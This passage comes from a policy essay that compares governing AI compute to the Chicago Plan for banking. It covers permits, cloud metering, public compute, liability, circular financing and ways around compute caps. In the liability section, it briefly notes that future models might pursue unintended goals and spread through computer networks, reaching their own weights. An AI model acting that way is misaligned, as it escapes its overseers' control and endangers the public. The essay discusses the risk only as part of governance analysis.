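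The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has a more conditional proposal. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. If a company crossed a set threshold, the government would offer it incentives to move resources to inference and new applications, or to work that makes further automation safer.

Both proposals resemble the "qualitative" control of credit that Simons rejected, because officials would decide which kinds of use deserved more compute. Officials would also need to tell those uses apart, but Gan points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. A company could meet a safety quota partly with work it wanted to do anyway.

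### Permits that put a price on risk

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes tradable compute permits modelled on the European carbon market. A regulator would define which training runs were high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them, and require developers to hold permits. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute.

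Christoph gives no multipliers, but suppose they are 0.8 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one. For a run of 20 units, the first would need 16 permits and the second 30. The careless developer pays almost twice as much, which is a real incentive to be more careful, but the multiplier doesn't stop it from going ahead if it can afford 30 permits. Christoph accepts that permits would be only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications.

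The multiplier also weakens the cap on total compute. If the regulator issues 100 permits, developers can use 125 units of compute in total if each has a multiplier of 0.8 (100 ÷ 0.8), but only about 67 if each has a multiplier of 1.5. The regulator would have to keep adjusting the number of permits to hold the total at 100. The constructed design avoids this by not adjusting the unit for safety.

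Christoph compares the permits to the capital rules that make banks hold more equity against riskier assets. The permits resemble those rules more than they resemble the Chicago Plan, whose reserve rule treats every dollar of deposits alike. The resemblance is also encouraging for the permits, because variable capital requirements accounted for most of the reduction in business-cycle swings in Benes and Kumhof's simulation.

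The carbon market also shows the risk of setting the quantity too high. European regulators at first handed out too many permits, and the price crashed. Similarly, a compute issuer that released 100 units when developers wanted only 80 would not limit anything. European regulators later tightened the cap, and according to Christoph, emissions covered by the scheme have now fallen by about 47 per cent.

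Which activity a cap covers matters as much as the cap's size. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes an annual limit on the operations that companies use for consumer inference, but not for training, to make AI more efficient. After moving 20 units to training, the developer in the example would need fewer allowances under this scheme and more permits under Christoph's. Either scheme on its own encourages companies to shift compute to the activity it leaves uncapped. A single issuer of units for both activities would not create that incentive.

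### Cloud companies as meters and enforcers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, wanted companies that supply compute to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The suppliers would have four jobs:

- protecting models and infrastructure from theft and attack;
- keeping records of how much compute customers use;
- verifying who the customers are and what they are doing;
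- restricting access for customers who break the rules.

The operators in the constructed design would do much the same. Heim and colleagues judged that suppliers could probably tell whether a large job was training or inference, and how much compute it had used, from information they mostly had already. An operator could therefore detect that 20 units had moved from serving customers to a training run. But it could not check what data the developer was training on, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the developer's code and data. The gate would therefore need its own access to the model.

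The proposal does not limit the total quantity of compute or separate suppliers from developers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own chips, so that a developer could not escape them by calling its use internal. A company like Google would therefore have to keep records on itself and, in principle, cut off its own access to compute.

The proposal was built around President Biden's Executive Order 14110, under which the US government had begun requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend record-keeping to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the order he signed in June 2026 relies on voluntary tests of models instead. There are also technical doubts, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*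 (2026) finds that the main policies relying on compute controls assume the controls are technically feasible without showing that they are.

Cloud companies could still do this work under very different policies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a supplier enforcing export controls could also monitor a pool of compute that its users share.

### Public compute

Governments also supply some compute themselves, mostly to researchers who cannot afford enough of it. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes several such programmes. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource combines government supercomputers with computing credits and other resources donated by companies. EuroHPC, a European programme with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, gives researchers free access to supercomputers if their applications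 succeed. Companies can apply too, provided they publish their results. In China's national computing network, compute is more like a utility that researchers pay to use.

These programmes generally both provide the compute and decide who may use it, two powers that a Chicago Plan would separate. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* notes that administrators, not users, set the eligibility and allocation rules for the US resource. Simons would have objected to officials choosing the uses of most of the country's compute. That objection is weaker when private companies control nearly all of it and the public programme serves people those companies neglect.

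The American programme is also tiny by frontier standards. Nagar and Eaves put it at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, half of one unit in the example.

California's version, CalCompute, has not got that far. A state law of September 2025 provides for a 14-member consortium to design a public cloud for researchers and others. The text published by Counsel Stack requires the consortium to report on the project's cost, governance and rules for use, so the law leaves the choice of users open. The report is due by 1 January 2027. But the consortium cannot form until the legislature funds CalCompute, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which is campaigning for the money. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* showed no report on file in August 2026.

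If CalCompute gets chips, the state could control the amount of compute without choosing the projects that use it. It could set the size of the cluster and give blocks of time to several independent foundations or universities, each of which would choose projects by its own criteria. These institutions would have no shareholders to lose money on a bad choice, but a researcher rejected by one could apply to another.

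### Which powers does each scheme separate?

| Scheme | Who sets the quantity? | Who chooses the uses? | Who judges safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed design | Issuer | Allocators | Separate gate |
| Christoph's permits | Regulator, for high-stakes training | Developers that buy permits | Evaluators, who influence the price |
| Cloud companies as intermediaries | Nobody | Developers and cloud companies | Government sets rules that cloud companies help enforce |
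| Public compute | Government, for its own programme | Programme administrators | Usually outside the programme's role |

None of the three published schemes has an independent allocator. Under Christoph's scheme, developers buy their own permits and decide how to use them, so a rich developer doesn't need an outside investor to approve a particular run. This resembles the Currie–Fisher version of the Chicago Plan, which controlled the quantity of money but left the banks in place.

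An independent allocator would add a second opinion from someone whose own money was at risk. But the developer would have to reveal its plans to a company that might also be funding its competitors, and wait for an answer before moving any chips. When usage grew far faster than Anthropic had planned, it had to respond within months. With an allocator, it would have had to negotiate each large shift of chips between research and customers, unless the original agreement let it move some on its own.

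## Where does the comparison between compute and money break down?

Simons and his colleagues wanted to stop banks from creating money whenever they made a loan. A company cannot create chips by assigning them. If a developer has 100 units of compute and moves 20 from its customers to a training run, the customers lose 20 and the total stays at 100. The practice that the Chicago Plan would have ended therefore has no direct counterpart in the control of compute.

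Overbooking compute is the closest equivalent to a bank creating deposits, but an operator that promises more units than its chips can supply does not increase how much work gets done. People can, however, buy goods with a bank's extra deposits just as well as with cash, for as long as others accept them. The constructed design's ban on overbooking protects customers from broken promises, but it does not limit how much computing anyone can do.

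### An issuer that can restrict but not create

A monetary authority can create money at almost no cost. If banks cut their lending and the money supply shrinks, the authority can buy bonds with new money to make up the difference. A compute issuer can only let people use chips that already exist. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply of advanced chips as inelastic, partly because the machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The issuer could halve the number of units overnight but would have to wait for more chips to be made before doubling it.

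A limit on compute also causes a lasting loss of output that a limit on money does not. If a country had half as much money, and all its prices, wages and debts were also halved, people could buy the same goods as before. The adjustment could be very painful, as the 1930s showed, but the country would not be permanently poorer. With half as much compute, it would lose half the work its chips could have done. Benes and Kumhof could present the Chicago Plan as a way to raise output, but a compute version would start by lowering it, and its supporters would have to justify that loss by the gain in AI safety.

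Money can also be reused after it is spent. The $1,000 that an investment trust lends to Company A can pay a supplier, return to the trust and fund another loan. An hour of compute can be used only once. The developer can pay the allocator a fee but cannot return the hour, so an allocator resembles a wholesaler of perishable goods more than a lender.

A compute issuer can correct an oversupply more easily than a central bank can. Its units expire at the end of the quarter, so it can release fewer the next time, whereas a central bank that has created too much money has to find a way to withdraw it.

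The chips wear out too, or newer ones make them uneconomic. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found mixed evidence on how fast this happens. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but rapid innovation could shorten their useful lives. The shorter the life, the more an operator must charge to recover the cost. Chips that cost $1 billion must bring in $250 million a year if they last four years, but $167 million if they last six.

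Most debt for AI investment has so far had a term of more than ten years and has paid for buildings rather than the chips inside them. The Bank warns that lenders may not want to offer loans as short as a chip's life. The Chicago Plan fits compute rather well here, because a shareholder-funded company owes nobody a fixed sum and so can survive if its chips lose their value two years early.

Chips are also not interchangeable the way dollars are. Besides speed, Sastry and colleagues list differences in memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the rate at which chips send data to each other. Large training runs depend heavily on that last rate, because thousands of chips must keep combining their results. If a unit were defined only by operations per second, an operator could satisfy it with chips that are well suited to answering customers' questions but nearly useless for training. The issuer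 might need several kinds of unit, and would have to revise the exchange rates between them as software improved.

### Why chips are easier to control than money

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. They rate a trained model on the same properties:

| Property | Meaning | Compute | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Outsiders can find it | High | Low |
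| Excludability | An owner can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | People can measure and verify the amount | High | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | Few organisations can produce it | High | High |

Their evidence for compute was strong in 2024. The Iowa data centre that trained GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and by one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centres in the world were that large in 2023. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML made. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, although that figure excludes Google's TPUs because they are not GPUs.

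Among these properties, concentrated supply seems better supported by later evidence than detectability. In July 2026 the Bank of England still described much of AI hardware production as highly specialised and dominated by a few companies. But Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that newer methods have made it more feasible to train large models on scattered hardware, without one big cluster for a regulator to find.

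Because of the four properties, a compute issuer would have less trouble with substitutes than a monetary authority does, at least while frontier models need advanced chips. The Chicago Plan's supporters worried about near-monies because almost any trusted company can issue a promise that people treat as money. A company can't produce an advanced chip just by issuing a promise.

But these properties make compute a convenient place to apply control, not the source of the danger. Trained models have much lower ratings in the table for detectability and quantifiability.

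### The thing that multiplies is the model

A developer can copy a file of weights at almost no cost, so trained models are a better match than chips for the deposits that banks create. Two standard approximations show how much use a developer can get from one training run. In these approximations, *N* is the number of weights, also called parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

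training compute = 6*ND* operations

inference compute = 2*N* operations per token

A model with *N* weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process each token, or about 2*N* operations. Training also requires calculating how to adjust every weight, which takes about another 4*N* operations per token.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights (*N* = 10¹²) and trains on 100 trillion tokens (*D* = 10¹⁴). Training takes 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the 20-unit run in the constructed design. With the same amount of compute, the finished model could generate:

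6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is three times as much text as the model trained on. The result is the same for a model of any size, because *N* cancels out and leaves 3*D*.

If training took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same cluster could then produce about 35 million tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second each, it could run about 350,000 copies of the model at once. This assumes the cluster is as efficient at inference as at training, which is generous because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster would run about 35,000 copies, which is still a very large workforce to have available as soon as training ends.

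Developers seem to use more compute for running models than for final training runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference, and predicts that it will shift further towards inference. OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a similar ratio if only final training runs count as training, but a very different one if experiments and other research count too.

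The comparison with deposits still isn't exact, because a deposit costs almost nothing to maintain, while every running copy needs a continuous supply of compute. At the efficiency assumed above, an H100 is fast enough to run about two copies, so a million H100s could run about two million. Each running copy is already fully backed by hardware, in the sense that no operator can run more copies than its chips allow. An issuer that limited all compute would also limit how many copies could run at once.

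A compute issuer could not limit how long a trained model lasted. A bank deposit created by a loan disappears when the borrower repays it, but the weights from earlier training runs remain even if the issuer releases no compute units for the next quarter. Stored at one byte per weight, the example model would take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the model, compared with the roughly 174,000 needed to train it in 100 days.

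| | Bank deposits | Compute | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the quantity grow? | A bank makes a loan | Someone builds and installs chips | Someone trains a model or copies its weights |
| What remains after use? | The money, in someone else's account | Nothing of the hours used | The weights |
| Is one unit as good as another? | Yes, if the bank is sound | No, chips suit different jobs | No, models differ in ability |
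| Can an authority reduce the quantity? | Yes, by selling assets or raising interest rates | Yes, by releasing fewer units | Not reliably, once copies have spread |

A compute issuer therefore controls how fast new models can appear but has little control over existing ones. Each quarter's training adds to a stock of models that the issuer cannot shrink. If a model is too dangerous to be widely held, someone has to judge that before its weights spread, because a decision about next quarter's units would come too late.

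The distinction between training and running a model is not firm either. Extra inference can make an existing model more capable, sometimes at a cost that Ansari compares to that of a small training run. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a rough measure that adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight. If the weights were equal, ten times as much inference would raise the measure as much as ten times as much training. An allocator that assigned units only to inference could therefore still increase what AI can do.

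### A lender can lose only what it lent

If Company A fails, the trust that lent it $1,000 can lose at most $1,000. The trust's shareholders bear nearly all of the direct financial loss, so they have good reason to care whether the loan will succeed.

Bank lending can also harm outsiders, as it does in banking crises. But much of that harm comes from bank runs, which shareholder funding prevents. Shareholder funding would not prevent harm from an AI model that made money for its allocator and developer while a customer used it to attack someone else.

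A small deployment can still cause widespread harm. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a model that designs a new pathogen. The model might run only briefly, but its users could share the design widely. Future models might also pursue goals that nobody intended and spread through computer networks. This risk could be worse inside the company developing the model, where the model may be able to access private code and its own weights.

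Suppose Allocator A expects to make $500 million from assigning 20 units to a model, but the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, twice A's profit. If that profit is a fair measure of the model's benefit, the project should not go ahead. The table shows what A would do under different rules if it has $4 billion in capital and cares only about expected profit.

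| Rule | Most that A's side can pay | Expected cost | Does A go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| Liability up to A's capital | $4 billion | $40 million | Yes |
| Double liability for shareholders | $8 billion | $80 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for $20 billion | $20 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance for $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | No |

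Double liability has a precedent from the period of the Chicago Plan. Until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed US national bank could owe an additional sum, up to the face value of their shares. In this example, double liability adds only $40 million to the expected cost, because even twice A's capital is small compared with the damage. A would give up the project only if someone on its side had to cover more than $50 billion.

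Compulsory insurance could in principle close the gap. An insurer with $100 billion at stake would also want to test the model and inspect the developer's safeguards before agreeing to a price, so it would act like a private capability gate. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there have been none of this kind. They also rely on covering many small, separate risks that rarely cause losses at the same time. Hundreds of thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws, so they could all fail in the same week.

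Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The US Price–Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators carry insurance and, under later amendments, contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. It also caps their total liability, which leaves the public with the risk of the worst accidents. The United States relies on licensing and inspection to prevent them.

The same division of labour seems sensible for AI. Liability and insurance could give allocators and developers a strong reason to avoid harms costing millions or a few billion dollars, provided victims could trace the harm to a particular model. They would do little to prevent harms too large for any company to pay for, or too severe for money to make up for. Sastry and colleagues recommend reserving compute-based controls for risks that justify acting in advance, and these harms are the clearest examples. Simons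 could leave lending decisions to shareholders because their money covered most of the possible losses, but an allocator's shareholders cannot offer the same protection.

### When suppliers fund their own customers

Lending chips doesn't create more of them, but the financing of chips can still expand and contract with investors' mood. In one example of "circular financing" given by the Bank of England, a technology company invests in an AI company, which then buys the technology company's products.

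Suppose a chip supplier buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, and the developer uses the cash to buy $10 billion of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The supplier gets its $10 billion back and reports it as sales, but in substance it has exchanged $4 billion worth of manufacturing for a stake in its customer. If the developer fails, the supplier loses the value of the shares and a buyer for its next chips.

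Nvidia has done this on a large scale, spending $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year before (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. James Kisner, an analyst, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed", since a fall in AI spending would reduce both its sales and the value of its investments.

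Nvidia has also guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, of which $105 billion supports a single data-centre project in Ohio. Chip designers often give lenders another kind of guarantee, that the chips securing a loan will keep a certain value, according to a Federal Reserve report summarised by Fan Zhijing (2026) in the Chinese outlet Yicai. If the chips become obsolete early, the designer has to pay just as demand for its old products is falling.

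Cloud companies finance customers in a similar way. Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*, reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested $10 billion in 2026. Baker argues that these investments also helped Anthropic indirectly by encouraging other investors.

Suppliers do not pay for most of the demand themselves. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, twice what it spent on shares in nine months. The $23 billion from Amazon and Alphabet is less than a tenth of the $269.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Still, outsiders cannot easily tell how much demand would remain without the suppliers' help. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) makes this point about the whole AI industry.

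The wider commitments are much larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, reports that seven technology companies have more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started. They also have more than $2 trillion in guarantees of assets' future value and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require payment even for unused capacity. None of this appears on their balance sheets as debt. The Federal Reserve cautions that the figures are not directly comparable with debt, because they add up payments due over many years without discounting them. Many of the guarantees may never cost anything.

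These arrangements partly restore the argument from credit swings. Fisher thought tying money to credit was dangerous because a change in bankers' confidence moved both at once. In the AI industry, a rise in confidence pushes up share prices, which lets suppliers finance more customers, who order more chips. A loss of confidence reverses each step. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is becoming more likely to spread to others.

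But a bust in AI investment would differ from a banking bust, in which deposits disappear and people run short of money, because the chips would still exist and would become cheaper. A fall in confidence that ruined several AI companies could therefore make a dangerous training run easier to afford. A safety regulator would then have more buyers to watch while financial regulators were trying to contain the losses.

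The financial danger may also be manageable. In July, Bank of England staff modelled a collapse in AI valuations in which US share prices fell by 45 per cent over six quarters. British output fell by 2.2 percentage points in this scenario, but tougher stress tests had already shown that British banks could withstand a shock of that size. However, the staff studied Britain, and US banks are more exposed. AI companies have also borrowed much more since then.

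The constructed design would remove some of this circularity. An allocator funded only by shares would have no lenders for a chip designer to reassure. But the designer could buy the allocator's shares, giving it money to bid for more units, which would encourage operators to order more chips. To prevent this, the design would need a rule like the one Simons proposed for investment corporations, limiting how much of an allocator any supplier could own.

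Financial regulators could also address circular financing without deciding which models get compute. In *The Fed doesn’t know who’s financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, Gomes (2026) wants the Federal Reserve to learn much more about who has lent to whom. Gomes adds, and Simons would have agreed, that central bankers "have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding".

### Money backed by compute

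A few proposals would turn compute into money, and under these, fractional-reserve banking, which the Chicago Plan would have ended, does have a direct counterpart. In *Increasing Value From Compute*, Gelfond proposes that a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft issue a currency called the dauer. A holder could exchange one dauer at any time for an hour on a standard type of computer, or spend it like any other money. Gelfond has held patents on the idea for years and is looking for a company willing to build it.

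Computers become cheaper, so an hour on today's machine will be worth less later. Gelfond would compensate holders with extra dauers, and would sometimes move the standard to a better machine. If the price of an hour fell by 30 per cent in a year, someone with 100 dauers would need about 143 to keep the same value (100 ÷ 0.7). The cloud company would set the bonus rate, choose the standard machine and decide how many dauers to issue. A reader commenting below the essay objects that these are monetary policy decisions, made by a company with a financial interest in the result.

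The company's profit would come from holders who did not redeem. If it could supply a million hours a day and holders redeemed 5 per cent of their dauers on a normal day, it could issue 20 million dauers and meet every request, just as an ordinary bank can have more deposits than reserves. If holders lost confidence and all asked for their hours at once, it could meet only one in twenty requests that day. Gelfond would offer extra dauers to those who agreed to wait. The same reader compares this to a bank that pays its depositors not to withdraw during a run.

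A rule of 100 per cent reserves would be hard to apply to compute, because nobody can store an hour of it. Gelfond suggests comparing the number of dauers with all the compute the company's machines will supply over their lifetimes, and would allow more dauers if the company had other reserves to buy back the excess. But a machine that lasts five years will supply 43,800 hours, so by this standard it fully backs 43,800 dauers. If all their holders came on the first day, the machine could serve only 24 of them that day, and the last would have to wait five years.

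Gold can back a banknote because it will still be in the vault tomorrow. Compute can't be stored, so a cloud company could keep a day's compute ready for every dauer holder only by owning enough machines to serve them all on the same day and leaving most of them idle. That would cost far more than the currency could earn. A dauer would therefore always be partly a loan to the company, however carefully the company limited the number it issued. The currency would also give one company the power to create money, ownership of the chips that backed it and a say in who could use them.

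## Could developers get round the separation?

In his 1936 article, reprinted in *Economic Policy for a Free Society*, Henry Simons still considered a fixed quantity of money the right long-term aim. He no longer recommended it for immediate use because he feared it might only make the supply of near-monies more erratic.

Suppose the government fixes the total of cash and chequing deposits at $1,000, and people also hold $500 in savings accounts. In a boom they treat the $500 as nearly as good as cash, so they spend more of the $1,000. In a slump they try to turn their savings into cash, and there isn't enough for everyone. The official quantity stays at $1,000, but people behave as if it had risen and then fallen.

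Simons admitted that it was difficult even to define when a savings account was circulating as money. He thought banking would survive any law directed only at companies called banks, through "the reappearance of prohibited practices in new and unprohibited forms". He also thought nobody could predict those forms, so he kept adding restrictions. Savings banks would have to become mutual institutions or investment trusts, other corporations could borrow very little, and the law might have to limit trade credit and instalment sales.

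### What happened after 1844

Simons supposed that limits on banknotes had sped up the growth of deposits. Britain's Bank Charter Act of 1844 is the obvious test, because it made the Bank of England hold gold or silver against every note beyond the first £14 million and stopped other banks from expanding their note issues.

The Act worked as a limit on notes. The first return under it, in September 1844, showed £28.4 million in notes, with £14 million backed by securities and the rest by metal. According to *The English Banking System* (Withers and Palgrave, 1910), the part without metal backing had grown only to £18.45 million by 1910, and it grew because the Bank could add two-thirds of any note issue that another bank gave up.

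But the Act put no limit on deposits, and borrowers increasingly took their loans as deposits instead of notes and paid by cheque. Withers and Palgrave say that the Act "quickened" this change, and by 1910 cheques were England's main currency. Banks treated their balances at the Bank of England as cash and usually built up liabilities of five to ten times that amount. Ludwig von Mises concluded in *The Theory of Money and Credit* that the Act had largely missed its aim, because the money it suppressed as notes had reappeared as deposits.

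The shift from notes to deposits had begun before the Act, however. London's private bankers had already found deposits more convenient than notes, and larger banks with no right to issue notes had operated in the city since 1833. Simons was right about the direction of the Act's effect, but deposits would probably have displaced notes anyway, so the size of that effect is hard to establish.

The government also in effect suspended the limit during the crisis of 1847. Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future* that it did so because the limit made it difficult for the Bank of England to lend to others in an emergency. A government might similarly suspend a limit on compute if a rival country seemed about to overtake its own.

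### Kumhof's countermeasures

Money substitutes are one of the standard objections to the Chicago Plan. In his 2026 presentation, Kumhof lists six ways to discourage them:

1. The government accepts only public money, for example in payment of taxes.
2. It does not insure private liabilities as it now insures deposits.
3. The tax system stops favouring borrowing and starts favouring equity.
4. Regulators limit maturity mismatch, which means funding long-term loans with short-term debts.
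5. The law gives people incentives to pay in public money.
6. The law prohibits payment in private money.

Refusing to accept private money for taxes and withholding deposit insurance both work by making people trust that money less. A private claim is useful as money only while other people will accept it at face value, so a government that refuses it makes it less useful to everyone.

Substitutes for compute don't depend on trust in this way. A more efficient training method works for the developer that has it, even if nobody else knows about it. Countermeasures therefore have to target the chips, the companies or the information.

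### Getting more from each unit

Better algorithms and better data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Researchers express the gain as effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual compute

If efficiency rises tenfold, a developer with 10 units of compute can do what used to take 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the gain at 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6 times, but its results for three families of models range from no gain to 50 times.

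In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting frontier development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability, so it measures how quickly followers can reduce their compute use rather than how quickly the leaders advance.

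The table applies these rates to the constructed design's 20-unit training run to show how long it would be before one unit could produce an equally capable model.

| Efficiency gain a year | Source of the rate | Time until 1 unit replaces 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4 years 4 months |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 20 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 16 months |
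| 60× | MIRI | 9 months |

If training became 10 times more efficient each year, an issuer that wanted to stop models from becoming more capable would have to cut its 100 units to 10 after one year and to 1 after two. But the same units also serve customers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year. If each of the 10 units left after the first year did three times as much work, customers would get only 30 per cent of the service they had before. Because the issuer sets a single total for both uses, it cannot offset more efficient training without cutting deeply into existing services.

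These rates might fall if compute stopped growing, because some of the past gains depended on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. The study attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. With a fixed amount of compute, those benefits would stop growing.

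Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the most important past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. An issuer might therefore slow the search for new algorithms as well as the use of existing ones.

This evidence has limits too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extends its results to runs 100,000 times larger than its experiments, which used at most 10¹⁸ operations. Epoch AI also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Better data would keep helping developers even if their compute were fixed.

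Developers can also get more from a model by running it for longer. The best available measurement comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer. Neither comparison isolates the effect of running a model for longer, because reasoning models also receive different training.

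A limit on all compute would still cover this substitute, but it blurs the allocator's distinction between training and use.

It also makes the unit harder to define. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per operation therefore rose by about 77 per cent (4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.77). An issuer that counted only operations would have missed that increase.

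### Copying what others have trained

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The clearest measurement of how much compute this saves comes from DistilBERT, an old, small model. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. A comparable figure for a current frontier model is hard to find.

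Companies with little compute have a strong reason to use distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, combined. But distillation probably doesn't fully explain how such companies keep up, because some studies of efficiency tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid gains.

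Distillation requires a teacher model that somebody has already trained, so the issuer can still delay the first model to reach a new level of capability. The allocators lose more of their power than the issuer does. If they all refused a developer the 20 units it wanted for a model like one already on the market, the developer could distil that model instead. If distillation saved as much as it did for DistilBERT, the developer would need only about 0.6 of a unit, which few allocators would examine closely.

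Downloading released weights saves the entire cost of training. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

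Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Similar scores on general benchmarks do not prove that Moonshot had caught up in cyber capabilities. But a gate that holds back a closed model for a year would achieve little if a similar open model appeared after four months.

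In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the leading open models at about 1,000 gigabytes, the same size as the example model that 13 H100s could hold. Once such a model is public, no allocator can deny it to someone who has the hardware. The issuer can still limit how many copies run at once. That limit matters for replacing workers or automating research, but less for a misuse that takes only one copy.

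### Chips outside the system

Distributed training spreads one run over many sites, which makes the chips harder for a regulator to find, although it does not reduce the compute required. There seems to be no good measurement of how much frontier capacity it could replace. Barnett considers distributed training a serious threat to compute limits because both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods.

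If distributed training works well enough, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. The 20-unit run needs 200,000 H100s for three months. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that roughly 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the run would use 1 to 2 per cent of them. An issuer that tracked 98 per cent of the world's AI chips could still miss enough for this run.

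Governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or by monitoring smaller clusters. Barnett warns that smaller clusters would be harder to track and more intrusive to monitor. In the constructed design, operators would also have to combine their records, because a run split among several of them might look ordinary to each one.

A national issuer has no authority over chips in other countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, but it would supply about 8 units a quarter. If the site did nothing else and ran as efficiently as the example assumes, it could complete the 20-unit run in a little over seven months. With the 141,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for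 early 2028, the run would take just over four months.

China is much further from matching total American supply. One obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip's processors with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, it would have as much memory as Nvidia. But Nvidia is expected to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

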